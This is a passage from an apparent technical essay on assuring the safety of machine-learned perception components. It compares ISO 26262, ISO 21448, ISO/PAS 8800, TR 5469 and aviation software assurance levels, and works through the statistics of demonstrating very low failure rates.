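Published requirements show how far engineers get in specifying a learned function in practice. A sample requirement in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) is that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians who are "on or close to the crossing in their correct position". Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, want the specification to cover pose, activity, clothing, lighting and occlusion, and to set a detection range and a limit on uncertainty for each driving scenario.

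Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from the safety analysis instead. The true function from images to answers is usually unknown, so he works out how often the component may fail. For a camera system that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports, he derives a limit on missed signs of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Requirements like these specify where, when and how often a detector must be right, but whoever labels the images decides what counts as right.

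### Partial specifications and human limits

Engineers can sometimes avoid specifying a category that is hard to define, such as pedestrians, by setting a broader requirement, such as avoiding all obstacles. Salay and Czarnecki think that "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified precisely and programmed with radar or laser sensors. The broader requirement is not enough when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which is a person.

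Where engineers cannot avoid it, Salay and Czarnecki ask them to write the strongest partial specification they can. Unlike a set of examples, even a weak condition such as the height limit applies to images that nobody has collected. Engineers can use it to check the data, the trained network or its outputs on the road. For instance, if the detector is unsure about an object under 8 feet tall, the car can treat it as a pedestrian. Applying that rule to every object would be unrealistic, but it is useful as a fallback.

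Another kind of partial specification lists changes to the input that must not affect the output. A detector F is invariant under a change g if

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

In one of Salay and Czarnecki's examples, the detector must give the same answer after the transformation g moves the contents of the picture one pixel to the right. Taken literally, this requirement rules out every useful detector. After enough one-pixel moves, the pedestrian has left the frame, and the detector would still have to report one on an empty road. So the requirement needs to limit how far the contents may move in total.

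The amount of snow also needs a limit, since enough snow hides any pedestrian. To test invariance to snow, engineers need a program that adds realistic snow to pictures. Salay and Czarnecki suggest generative neural networks for this, which means using one learned component to help specify another. Invariance also does not make the original answer right, because a detector that never reports a pedestrian is invariant under every change.

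*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) uses human perception to set the limit on how much image change a system must tolerate. If a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the system's either. About 2,000 people took part in recognition experiments with eight common image transformations, and the paper turns the results into requirements that a program can check automatically. Some require the system to stay correct, while others require only that its prediction stay the same. The paper applies the method to 13 image classifiers and concludes that such requirements are feasible and reusable.

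Engineers can test this kind of requirement without defining a pedestrian, which makes it the most practical of these remedies for degraded images. But it covers only the transformations that someone thought to include. Engineers can learn from an experiment how much blur people tolerate, but not that the training data contain no wheelchairs. Human performance may also be the wrong standard. Drivers sometimes fail to see a person in dark clothes at night, but a car with a thermal camera should not be excused for the same failure.

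### The dataset as the specification

If people can label images but cannot define the class, engineers might treat the labelled images as the specification. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system, partly does this. It requires the detector to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" when the radar indicates a collision is less than four seconds away, and to reject false positive input that "does not resemble the training data". The meaning of the second requirement depends on which images the team collected.

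A dataset can serve as the specification for ACAS Xu because the dataset is exhaustive. An exhaustive dataset of images is infeasible. Even for greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute for a specification because it is finite, may not represent the inputs the system will meet, and tends to contain too few dangerous cases, since these are rare. They would instead write requirements for the dataset, so that it covers the range of possible inputs and contains more examples where the risk is higher.

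European aviation guidance takes a similar approach. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers must define an operational design domain for the learned part itself, stating the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. They then use the domain's parameters and ranges to check whether the data are complete and representative. The automotive standard ISO 8800 mentions diversity of size, age and pose for pedestrians, according to *PCICF* (2025).

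People can check a dataset against such a list, but they will find gaps only in the attributes on it. *PCICF* also repeats an example from ISO 21448 in which detection algorithms ignore someone on a skateboard, who moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. A dataset could include every size, age and pose and still lack people moving at that speed.

### Where the need gets lost

Defenders of existing practice reply that most failures of conventional software also come from wrong or missing requirements. Showing that most do would require failure statistics, but the reply still works if such failures are merely common. Its strength depends on where the error arises. The requirement may not capture what people need, the dataset may not capture the requirement, or the trained network may not behave as the dataset specifies.

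The gap between need and requirement exists even in ACAS Xu. People need the aircraft not to collide, while the requirement on the network is to match the table. Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties that researchers had expected the system to have, such as turning when an intruder approaches head-on. Four of the ten fail in at least one of the five tables, although researchers had earlier proved these properties for some of the networks. A perfect copy of the tables would violate them too. Julian and colleagues' first network, for all its deviations, had fewer near-collisions in simulation than the table it copied, at 1.27 per 10,000 encounters against 1.55. They credit its smoother interpolation between grid points. (Their later array of smaller networks was about level with an updated table.)

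In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) modelled the networks and the aircraft together and worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder flying straight, they usually found a flight that ended this way in less than a minute.

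In one such flight, the drone is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back in. In another, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the drone is too slow to escape. An exact copy of the table might do no better in this second case, and Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range. For drones flying at 1,000 feet per second or more, they proved that a version with rounded inputs was safe. So engineers can sometimes specify the underlying need, which here is to avoid collisions, and verify that a system meets it, at least under idealised conditions.

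Learning does not cause any of this gap. People set up the optimisation that produced the tables, and mistakes in requirements carry over into a conventional program in the same way. ISO 21448 calls such a shortcoming an insufficiency of specification, whether or not the system contains a learned component. The reply is right on this point, and the difference is one of degree.

It is unclear how large that difference is in industry. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) reports interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on perception for vehicles. It found that written requirements fall behind as teams update their models. For example, when a system that used to detect objects starts to predict their movements, teams may never write down how accurate or how fast the predictions must be. But the interviewees also mentioned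 new sensors and safety tests that vary by country, which would cause trouble for conventional software too. Because the study had no comparison group, it cannot show that this problem is worse for learned components than for conventional software.

The dataset has no real counterpart in conventional software. A reviewer can argue from the limiter's line of code that it meets its requirement, even at speeds nobody tested. No similar argument links a million labelled photographs to the requirement "detect pedestrians". The FAA concludes that the lower-level requirements of a learned component "are the learned AI implementation". If so, checking the implementation against those requirements would mean comparing it with itself, which cannot reveal an error.

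Learned perception components therefore differ in kind from conventional software. Engineers can no longer reason from the cases they have tested to those they have not, and better requirements at the top of the V-model would not change that. They can count and repair every departure from the dataset in ACAS Xu. With a pedestrian detector, they can count the errors on the images they have but can only estimate the errors on all others.

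## Faults and insufficient performance in the safety standards

A pedestrian detector can miss someone even when no part of the car has broken and no programmer has made a mistake. Among road-vehicle standards, ISO 26262 covers harm from electronics that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers harm from electronics that work as built but not well enough. Engineers need to know which standard applies to an error because that affects both how they fix it and when the work is finished.

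### What each standard covers

Under ISO 26262, functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour. A system malfunctions when it fails or does something its designers did not intend. The cause is a fault, such as a broken wire or a wrong line of code. The first edition, from 2011, expressly excluded nominal performance, which is how well a system works when it has no faults. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the revised vocabulary of the standard, no longer states this exclusion but still covers only hazards that malfunctions cause.

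In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) explains what this leaves out. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against departures from it, but a car can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt someone. ISO 21448 therefore deals with "functional insufficiencies", of which there are two kinds:

- An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. For example, a car cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody put that sign in the specification.
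- A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way, such as a sensor's short range or a slow processor.

Both definitions also include failing to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising the car.

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification". Engineers can often name that circumstance for a radar, such as a metal sign just beyond the crest of a hill, but for a neural network they may know only that a particular image produced an error. In that case, the definition doesn't help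 them decide what else to test.

An insufficiency in one part need not endanger anyone by itself. ISO describes a car that steers itself on the motorway while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Someone is harmed only if one triggering condition makes the car steer wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and another triggering condition keeps the camera from detecting the inattention.

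### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous for a given car and whether its engineers know about them. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a person on a crossing in daylight, for whom the car brakes | Area 4: a person in a carnival costume, whom nobody tested but whom the car would recognise |
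| Hazardous | Area 2: a low sun that blinds the camera | Area 3: a man whose torso is hidden by the surfboard he is carrying, whom the car would miss |

Engineers first describe the function and its known limits. They identify the hazards and set an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk may remain. Then they search for insufficiencies and conditions that could trigger them. If the car's response to a low sun is unacceptable, they can fit a better camera, switch the function off in such light or hand control back to the driver. Once the change works, the scenario moves from area 2 to area 1.

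Area 3 is harder to shrink because nobody has a list of what is in it. Engineers search for its contents with long test drives, simulations and, since the 2022 edition, monitoring of cars already on the road. If they find a scenario like the man with the surfboard, it moves to area 2, and they treat it like the low sun. They have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they do not have to empty either area.

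Retraining a learned component to reduce one risk can disturb the measures against others. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged, also warns of this. For example, retraining the detector for a low sun might make it miss the person in the carnival costume. Engineers can repeat their tests on area 1, but those tests don't cover a scenario that retraining moves from area 4 to area 3, because the engineers never identified it.

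### One missed pedestrian under both standards

Suppose the car does hit the man with the surfboard. How the standards classify the cause depends on what investigators find.

| Finding | Under ISO 26262 | Under ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| A memory cell failed and changed one of the network's weights | Random hardware fault | Outside its scope |
| The program that converted the network for the car's chip swapped red and blue | Systematic fault | Outside its scope |
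| The requirements for the training data never mentioned people carrying large objects | Debatable | Insufficiency of specification |
| The data included many such people, and the network recognises 97% of them, but not this man | Debatable | Performance insufficiency |

The last two findings are debatable because the general definition of a systematic failure seems to fit them. TR 5469 repeats the wording from IEC 61508, which describes such a failure as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". A frozen network misses the same image every time until its design is changed, for example by retraining. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them separate for the practical reason that the measures against them differ.

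Whether a miss counts as a malfunction also depends on how the requirement is worded. If the designers intended the car to brake for every pedestrian, each miss is a malfunction because it departs from their intent. But a network that recognises 97% of people carrying large objects works as intended if the designers wanted it to recognise at least 95%. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, from the manual for a safety analysis tool, defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform a function "as required", and notes that this is stronger than "as specified". On that reading, a poor specification can lead to a failure, and the third finding also comes under ISO 26262.

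So the missed pedestrian is both a systematic fault, by the general definition, and a functional insufficiency. What engineers can do next matters more than the label. They can correct the swapped colours, check the correction and be confident that this cause has gone. They have no such fix for the network that recognises 97% of people with large objects. More training might raise the figure to 98%, but someone would still have to decide whether missing the other 2% is tolerable.

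Some causes are hard to classify even with this division. If the labelling instructions covered people with large objects but the labellers skipped them, that is an identifiable development mistake, as with the swapped colours. Yet correcting the labels would only give the network a better chance of learning to detect these people, and would not ensure that the detector is reliable.

### Salay and Czarnecki's count

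Salay and Czarnecki assessed ISO 26262 in 2018, when ISO 21448 was still in preparation. They went through all the software development requirements in Part 6, which contains 83 methods. Judging by their categories, 32 are good practices for design and coding, 26 are for testing, 15 are for verification such as reviews and analysis, and 10 are for tolerating faults.

How strongly the standard recommends a method depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. D is the strictest, the reverse of the order in aviation. To measure how much of the standard would survive machine learning, the two researchers calculated a score for each level a:

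S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here C(m) is 1 if method m still works and 0 if not, and R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. If a level highly recommends two methods and recommends a third, and only the third still works, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. The percentages in the discussion of specifications are averages of these scores over the four levels.

Each score accounts for only one of the two problems, but a pedestrian detector has both. A method that fails under either problem also fails under both, so at most 26% of the verification methods (the share that works when the implementation is unreadable) and 52% of the testing methods (the share that works without a specification) would remain usable, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. The scoring is also binary, so a test that runs but reveals little about a network still counts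 in full.

Salay and Czarnecki proposed additions to Part 6 of the standard, including a decision gate before a team chooses machine learning, and requirements for data sets, model selection and training. They also noted that the SOTIF draft addressed hazards and vehicle tests but had no equivalent of Part 6 for software developers. ISO published guidance at that level six years later.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 joins the two standards

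That guidance is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2024), published in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, a preliminary form of standard. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system, and extends ISO 21448 for its functional insufficiencies. The corrupted weight and the swapped colours would be handled under ISO 26262, and the gap in the data requirements and the 97% recognition rate under ISO 21448. Both routes belong to one life cycle and end in one argument for the system's safety, so an error that is hard to classify is less likely to be missed by two separate teams.

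The document also adds material that neither parent standard had. It contains a model of how errors arise in AI systems, which engineers use to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. It sets out a life cycle for datasets, in which engineers analyse a dataset for safety problems, write requirements for it, and design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. One annex is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, similar to Salay and Czarnecki's.

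ISO/PAS 8800 also has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which applies to functions that need awareness of the situation around or inside the car. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 covers an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO 21448 does not. Hazard analysis remains part of the engineering of the whole vehicle.

ISO/PAS 8800 offers very little guidance on how to reach an acceptably low risk. ISO states that detailed requirements for this are "not possible" because applications vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. Each project has to build its own assurance argument instead, so a car maker can follow the document closely and still not know whether its detector is good enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also relies on project-specific arguments.

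ISO lists the first edition of the guidance as due to be revised. Two proposed parts, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements, entered the system on 10 February 2026, according to a list of new work items (ISO, 2026).

### Sorting AI by what existing standards can cover

ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, applies to all industries and builds on IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. Ladkin quoted a draft of its classification. The three classes in the published version closely match the three positions in the wider dispute.

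| Class | Definition | Matching position |
|---|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards | Existing practice is enough |
| II | Existing standards cover it only partly, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough | Existing practice needs extending |
| III | Existing standards do not cover it, and no known methods reduce the risk enough | Existing concepts fail |

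Parts of a single neural network can belong to different classes. According to TR 5469, the C++ libraries that do its arithmetic are Class I, while a deep learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III. Class I is possible if engineers set the parameters by hand, or can analyse and verify them after training. A network's class can also change over time, because Class III is defined by what nobody knew how to do when the document appeared. A new verification method could move an unchanged network from Class III to Class II.

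A separate scale describes what the technology is used for:

- Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system. At A1 it can make decisions automatically, as in a detector that applies the brakes, and at A2 it cannot, as in a diagnostic function.
- Level B covers AI used only while developing such a system, with the same subdivision.
- Level C covers AI that is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the emergency brakes have to act.
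- Level D covers AI that engineers have separated so thoroughly that it cannot affect the safety function.

At level D, engineers can apply existing risk concepts to all three classes, and the AI may keep learning in use. At every other level, the scheme allows only learning that finishes during development, and it has no solution for Class III. The scheme therefore gives a firm answer for a film recommender on the car's entertainment screen. For the pedestrian detector at A1, the answer depends on whether the detector is Class II or Class III, which people disagree about.

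TR 5469 is a technical report, so it only informs, whereas its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. In a rationale for new work that builds on TR 5469, the British standards body BSI argues that the general functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. However, *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for use together with existing functional safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* series, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft in spring 2026, and comments closed on 11 April.

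### Ordinary extension or a different kind of risk

Functional safety has absorbed a new technology before. According to TR 5469, the discipline first dealt mainly with random hardware failures, then shifted its attention to systematic failures when software took over safety functions. TR 5469 views machine learning as the next addition to the catalogue of measures against systematic failures, and considers it reasonable to adapt the traditional life cycle.

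An annex of TR 5469 assesses how the methods in IEC 61508's software part apply to AI. It lists nine of the ten methods for testing and integrating software modules as applicable. The exception is formal verification, which it describes as hardly possible for a whole AI system. Coding standards and static analysis suit the supporting libraries but are difficult to apply to the model. This agrees with Salay and Czarnecki's finding that an unreadable implementation hinders testing much less than verification.

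The annex supports the functional safety engineers less than the count suggests. It formally applies to Class I technology, which is defined as technology that existing standards can cover, and many entries are a single sentence stating that the method applies. Some entries are questionable. For example, the annex calls stateless design inappropriate for AI, but many frozen image networks are stateless, meaning that they carry nothing over from one cycle to the next.

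It also cites two existing standards for detecting people, which require a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever the technology. A learned component could be tested against this specification. But one of the two standards, IEC 61496, is for protective devices on machines, such as light curtains, which can stop the machine for anything that enters a zone. A car could make little progress if it braked for everything near the road.

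A SOTIF specialist would reply that looking for faults misses the main risk. A team could follow every method that ISO 26262 recommends at ASIL D, make no mistakes and still produce a detector that misses the man with the surfboard, since careful coding does not improve recognition. ISO says that a system without faults can still cause harm by failing to perceive its surroundings correctly, coping badly with variations in the input, or making decisions that people do not expect. It adds that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The Uber car's changing classification of the woman in Tempe is an example.

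This argument is convincing for perception but not for learned components in general. When a table specifies the right output for every input, as in the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, engineers can treat a network's departure from the table as an ordinary fault. Fault-based methods become less effective where the specification doesn't define the correct output, which is the case for much of what a pedestrian detector must do.

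### The missing stopping rule

A critic can still object that SOTIF names the problem without stating when engineers have done enough. ISO's definitions support the objection. They define unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and they leave the manufacturer to set the numbers. The example of an acceptance criterion is one accident per "X km", and the example of a validation target, the value that shows whether a car meets the criterion, is no hazardous behaviour in a test of "Y" hours.

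ISO 21448 provides the form of a stopping rule, and its bibliography includes a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright on conservative stopping rules for testing safety-critical software. Once a manufacturer has chosen X, statisticians can calculate how much failure-free driving would support it. The result holds only for the version of the network that did the driving and for conditions like those of the test. Area 3 consists of whatever the engineers have not thought of, so they cannot easily show that their test drives included a representative sample of it.

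ISO 26262 uses the same definition of unreasonable risk, so the vagueness is not peculiar to SOTIF. This is a stronger defence of the SOTIF standard than the argument that no single number would suit both an emergency brake that assists a driver and a driverless car. That argument supports different numbers for different functions, but it does not explain why the standard has none.

Software engineers working to ISO 26262 have finished once they have applied the methods for the required ASIL with adequate rigour and resolved the problems those methods revealed. They do not have to say how often the program will fail. The principle, according to Salay and Czarnecki, is that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk from software failures to an acceptable level. But if a detector has a known error rate of 3%, someone must still decide whether that rate is acceptable, however rigorously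 the detector was developed.

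## Why software received assurance levels instead of failure probabilities

Aviation regulators limit how often a dangerous failure may occur per flight hour, but they set no failure rate for the software that could cause it. Software instead gets a level from A to E, which determines how rigorously its developers must work. Some people see this as a precedent for learned components. Whether the precedent applies depends on why regulators made the exception and how well it has worked.

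### Targets for failures, levels for software

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on regulation 25.1309 for large aircraft, gives the numerical limits. They apply to failure conditions, which are the effects of failures or errors on the aircraft and people, such as the loss of every altitude display. Engineers assign each condition to one of five severity classes, which determines its limit. The five software levels correspond to these classes.

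| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ | D |
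| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour means an average of one failure per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, there is about a one in ten chance that the failure ever happens. They do not find the requirement excessive, because each aircraft has many critical systems.

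Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware. If each of two independent pumps has a 3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. A manufacturer can establish the failure rate of a single pump by running many pumps on a test bench. The FAA also forbids designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

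This calculation does not include mistakes in software. The FAA classifies mistakes in requirements, design or implementation as errors, which can cause failures but are not failures themselves. Engineers used to find such errors in simple systems through exhaustive testing, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can list all their states or run that many tests. Developers may then use development assurance instead, with DO-178C as the accepted guidance for software. The calculation also excludes mistakes by crews and mechanics, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often they will occur. Specialists instead judge whether a crew would notice a problem and respond in time.

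### Three billion hours without a failure

The arithmetic of testing explains why software has no number. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If testers have seen no failure in t hours, they can ask how high λ could still be. By the usual convention, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which so long a run without failure would have had only a 5% chance:

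e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3 / t

Testers need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years, to bring this bound down to 10⁻⁹. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours. For the lower classes, a limit of 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 hours, which 100 copies running day and night would complete in about four months, and a limit of 10⁻³ takes only 3,000 hours.

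In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for a way around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found none. They considered a stricter requirement, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. A program that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

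Testers can save time on slow systems by feeding a program its inputs faster than they would arrive in service. If a program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected time would fall to 1.3 years. But a flight control system already handles ten or more inputs a second, and slower systems usually do more work on each input, so each test takes longer. Someone also has to determine whether each answer is right.

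Developers could also extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down so much because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

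Engineers could also use redundancy, as with the pumps, by having three teams write the same program separately and the computer follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But the failures are not independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that is difficult for one team's program tends to be difficult for another's too. Testers could measure how often versions fail together, but showing that this happens less than once in a billion hours takes as long as testing a single program to that standard.

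Butler and Finelli call the result "a terrible bind". Regulators must either relax the requirement to a level that tests can demonstrate or give up showing by experiment that software meets it.

### What a level can mean

Aviation gave up trying to demonstrate failure probabilities for software. Numerical requirements for software errors were considered for the DO-178 guidance, but no method then available was judged to give results reliable enough for certification. According to the passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, DO-178C still gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as defect discovery rates, for much the same reason.

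Littlewood and Strigini object to this solution. They say regulators require a very low failure probability, find that nobody can prove it, and then certify the software by another method that is insufficient. If the 10⁻⁹ figure came from an analysis of the risk to passengers, it should cover failures from every cause, including design mistakes, which are no less dangerous to passengers. They would rather build systems that do not depend on such reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines, under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. They concede that regulators traditionally certified hardware without quantifying its design mistakes, though hardware was often simple enough for people to believe it had none.

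That concession suggests a better defence of levels. Rigorous development may give reviewers some confidence that a program contains no dangerous fault, even if it may not show that the program fails only once in a billion hours. If they are rightly 90% confident of this, there is at least a 90% chance that the program will never fail dangerously, however long the fleet flies. That is about as good as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft. A level would then stand for a degree of confidence that the program is free of faults. Such confidence also needs checking, which is the subject of *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014).

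### The precedent argument

The argument for treating learned components the same way rests on precedent. When nobody could show that software's failure probability was low enough, regulators accepted rigorous development instead, and flying remained safe. Learned components present the same difficulty, so regulators could accept rigorous data collection, training and testing in place of a probability.

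The FAA comes close to this in its AI roadmap. It expects the general regulations to suffice for learned components, and notes that they also sufficed when software first entered aircraft designs. It treats the existing method of assigning assurance levels as a starting point, but does not claim that the activities now required at each level would work for a neural network.

The precedent shows that regulators can approve a technology without a failure probability. Whether they should do so again depends on whether rigour produced safe software, whether it would do the same for a neural network, and whether a failure probability is as hard to establish for a network as it was for software.

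### Whether rigour prevents faults

The best evidence that it does is the accident record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from software that failed to meet its specification. If those aircraft had flown, for illustration, a billion hours, the 3/t formula would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of such accidents at 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for all the onboard software combined. That is close to the target, and no test programme could have shown it in advance.

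However, the record has no comparison group. All critical airborne software went through a rigorous process, so nobody can tell how much worse the record would have been with less rigour, or which activities improved it. Pilots and backup systems may also have prevented some software failures from becoming accidents.

Littlewood and Strigini show how little a development method's past successes prove about its next product. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody had any prior view of how good it was, the expected probability of another success is

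(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, this probability is 11/12, so the next program still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. A program counts as a success if it achieved ultra-high reliability, which takes decades of service to confirm. The formula also assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and the researchers know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects.

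The record is also much worse for requirements than for code. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all the failures of modern aircraft to inadequate checking of requirements. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, an automatic system called MCAS contributed to two fatal crashes. Its developers had not dealt with the consequences of a fault in a single sensor. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, complains more broadly that expensive analyses claiming accidents are extremely improbable are "so often wrong". So there is good evidence that rigour helps developers implement a specification correctly, but much of the difficulty with a pedestrian detector is that nobody can write the specification.

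### When nobody reads the weights

The methods behind the good record are fairly elementary. Bloomfield and Rushby list mainly code review, static analysis (checking code without running it) and testing. These methods are slow and expensive, but they work because engineers understand how the software behaves in every circumstance. Engineers seldom understand learned behaviour that well, so they are left with methods that treat the network as a black box, such as random testing and robustness checks, which Bloomfield and Rushby think give "very low confidence". They add that making an everyday system reliable enough for critical use takes different methods, not just more effort with the usual ones.

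The FAA notes that reviewers often cannot make sense of a network's weights or the properties of its training data. They also struggle with failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace the consequences, because they may be unable to identify the network's abnormal behaviour.

Developers could check labels, justify the choice of data and control each training run as carefully as programmers now control code. This would prevent some real mistakes, such as labellers skipping people who carry large objects. Someone who favours the precedent could reply that rigour should move to these activities, because the decisions are now made there. But nobody has a service record that links them to safe operation, so n is zero and Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives one half, which reflects only our ignorance.

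Regulators are trying to build such a record starting at the lower assurance levels. The FAA suggests beginning with functions whose failure would be minor, and thinks level D may be appropriate on small drones even for systems that could cause a loss of control. For now, European regulators also limit the levels at which they will accept learned components. This is a sensible way to gain experience, but the probability limit for minor failure conditions is a million times higher than the limit for catastrophic ones, so a component could perform well for years at level D with a failure rate that would be intolerable at level A.

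### A known error rate

The third question is the most damaging to the precedent. Regulators did not require a failure probability for software because nobody could measure one. For many learned components, engineers can measure an error rate, and it is far above the target.

Suppose a learned component finds the runway in camera images and guides the aircraft towards it. Tests show that it picks the wrong strip of ground once in 10,000 landings, and nothing else on board would catch the mistake. Its developers have followed every procedure for level A. If the safety engineers treat it like other level A software, they leave its errors out of the calculation and may report a catastrophic failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. With one-hour flights, the true figure is at least 10⁻⁴ per hour, 100,000 times higher.

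An assurance level would be misleading here, even though levels have never stood for failure rates. The engineers already know that the component makes dangerous errors, so the level can't be defended as confidence that the component is free of faults. They would have to put the measured error rate into the calculation and add protection. A monitor that missed only one in 100,000 of these errors would bring the total down to the target. But it would have to be that reliable on the landings where the component goes wrong, and fog over the runway could make both fail.

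The safety calculation needs the rate of dangerous failures of the whole function, which is harder to measure than the share of images a detector misreads. A detector that misreads 3% of images and receives ten a second makes 1,080 errors an hour, but the next image may correct most of them before the aircraft or car reacts.

A level could still describe how carefully developers built the conventional parts of a learned component, such as the code that runs the network, but it would have to appear alongside an error rate for what the network has learned. For the modest functions where learned components are likely to enter service first, the 3/t formula shows that engineers can test for such a rate in months. Developers of those functions therefore have a poor case for relying on process alone because the rate can't be measured, and the FAA itself leans towards evaluating the finished model.

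### The statistical precedent in IEC 61508

General industry, by contrast, has a precedent for using failure probabilities. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, and each SIL has a maximum failure probability. For functions that run continuously, SIL 4 requires less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. Annex D of Part 7 describes how to evaluate existing software statistically from its operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, examine the 2010 edition and set out the amount of evidence needed. The required failure-free operating time is about 3 times the reciprocal of the target failure rate for 95% confidence, and 4.6 times for 99%.

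| Requirement | Failure-free record for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Less than 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 460,000 hours |
| Less than 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours | 460 million hours |

The first row is achievable for a function such as an emergency shutdown, which acts only when something goes wrong, if testers can simulate the demands realistically. That row also matches the British nuclear limit.

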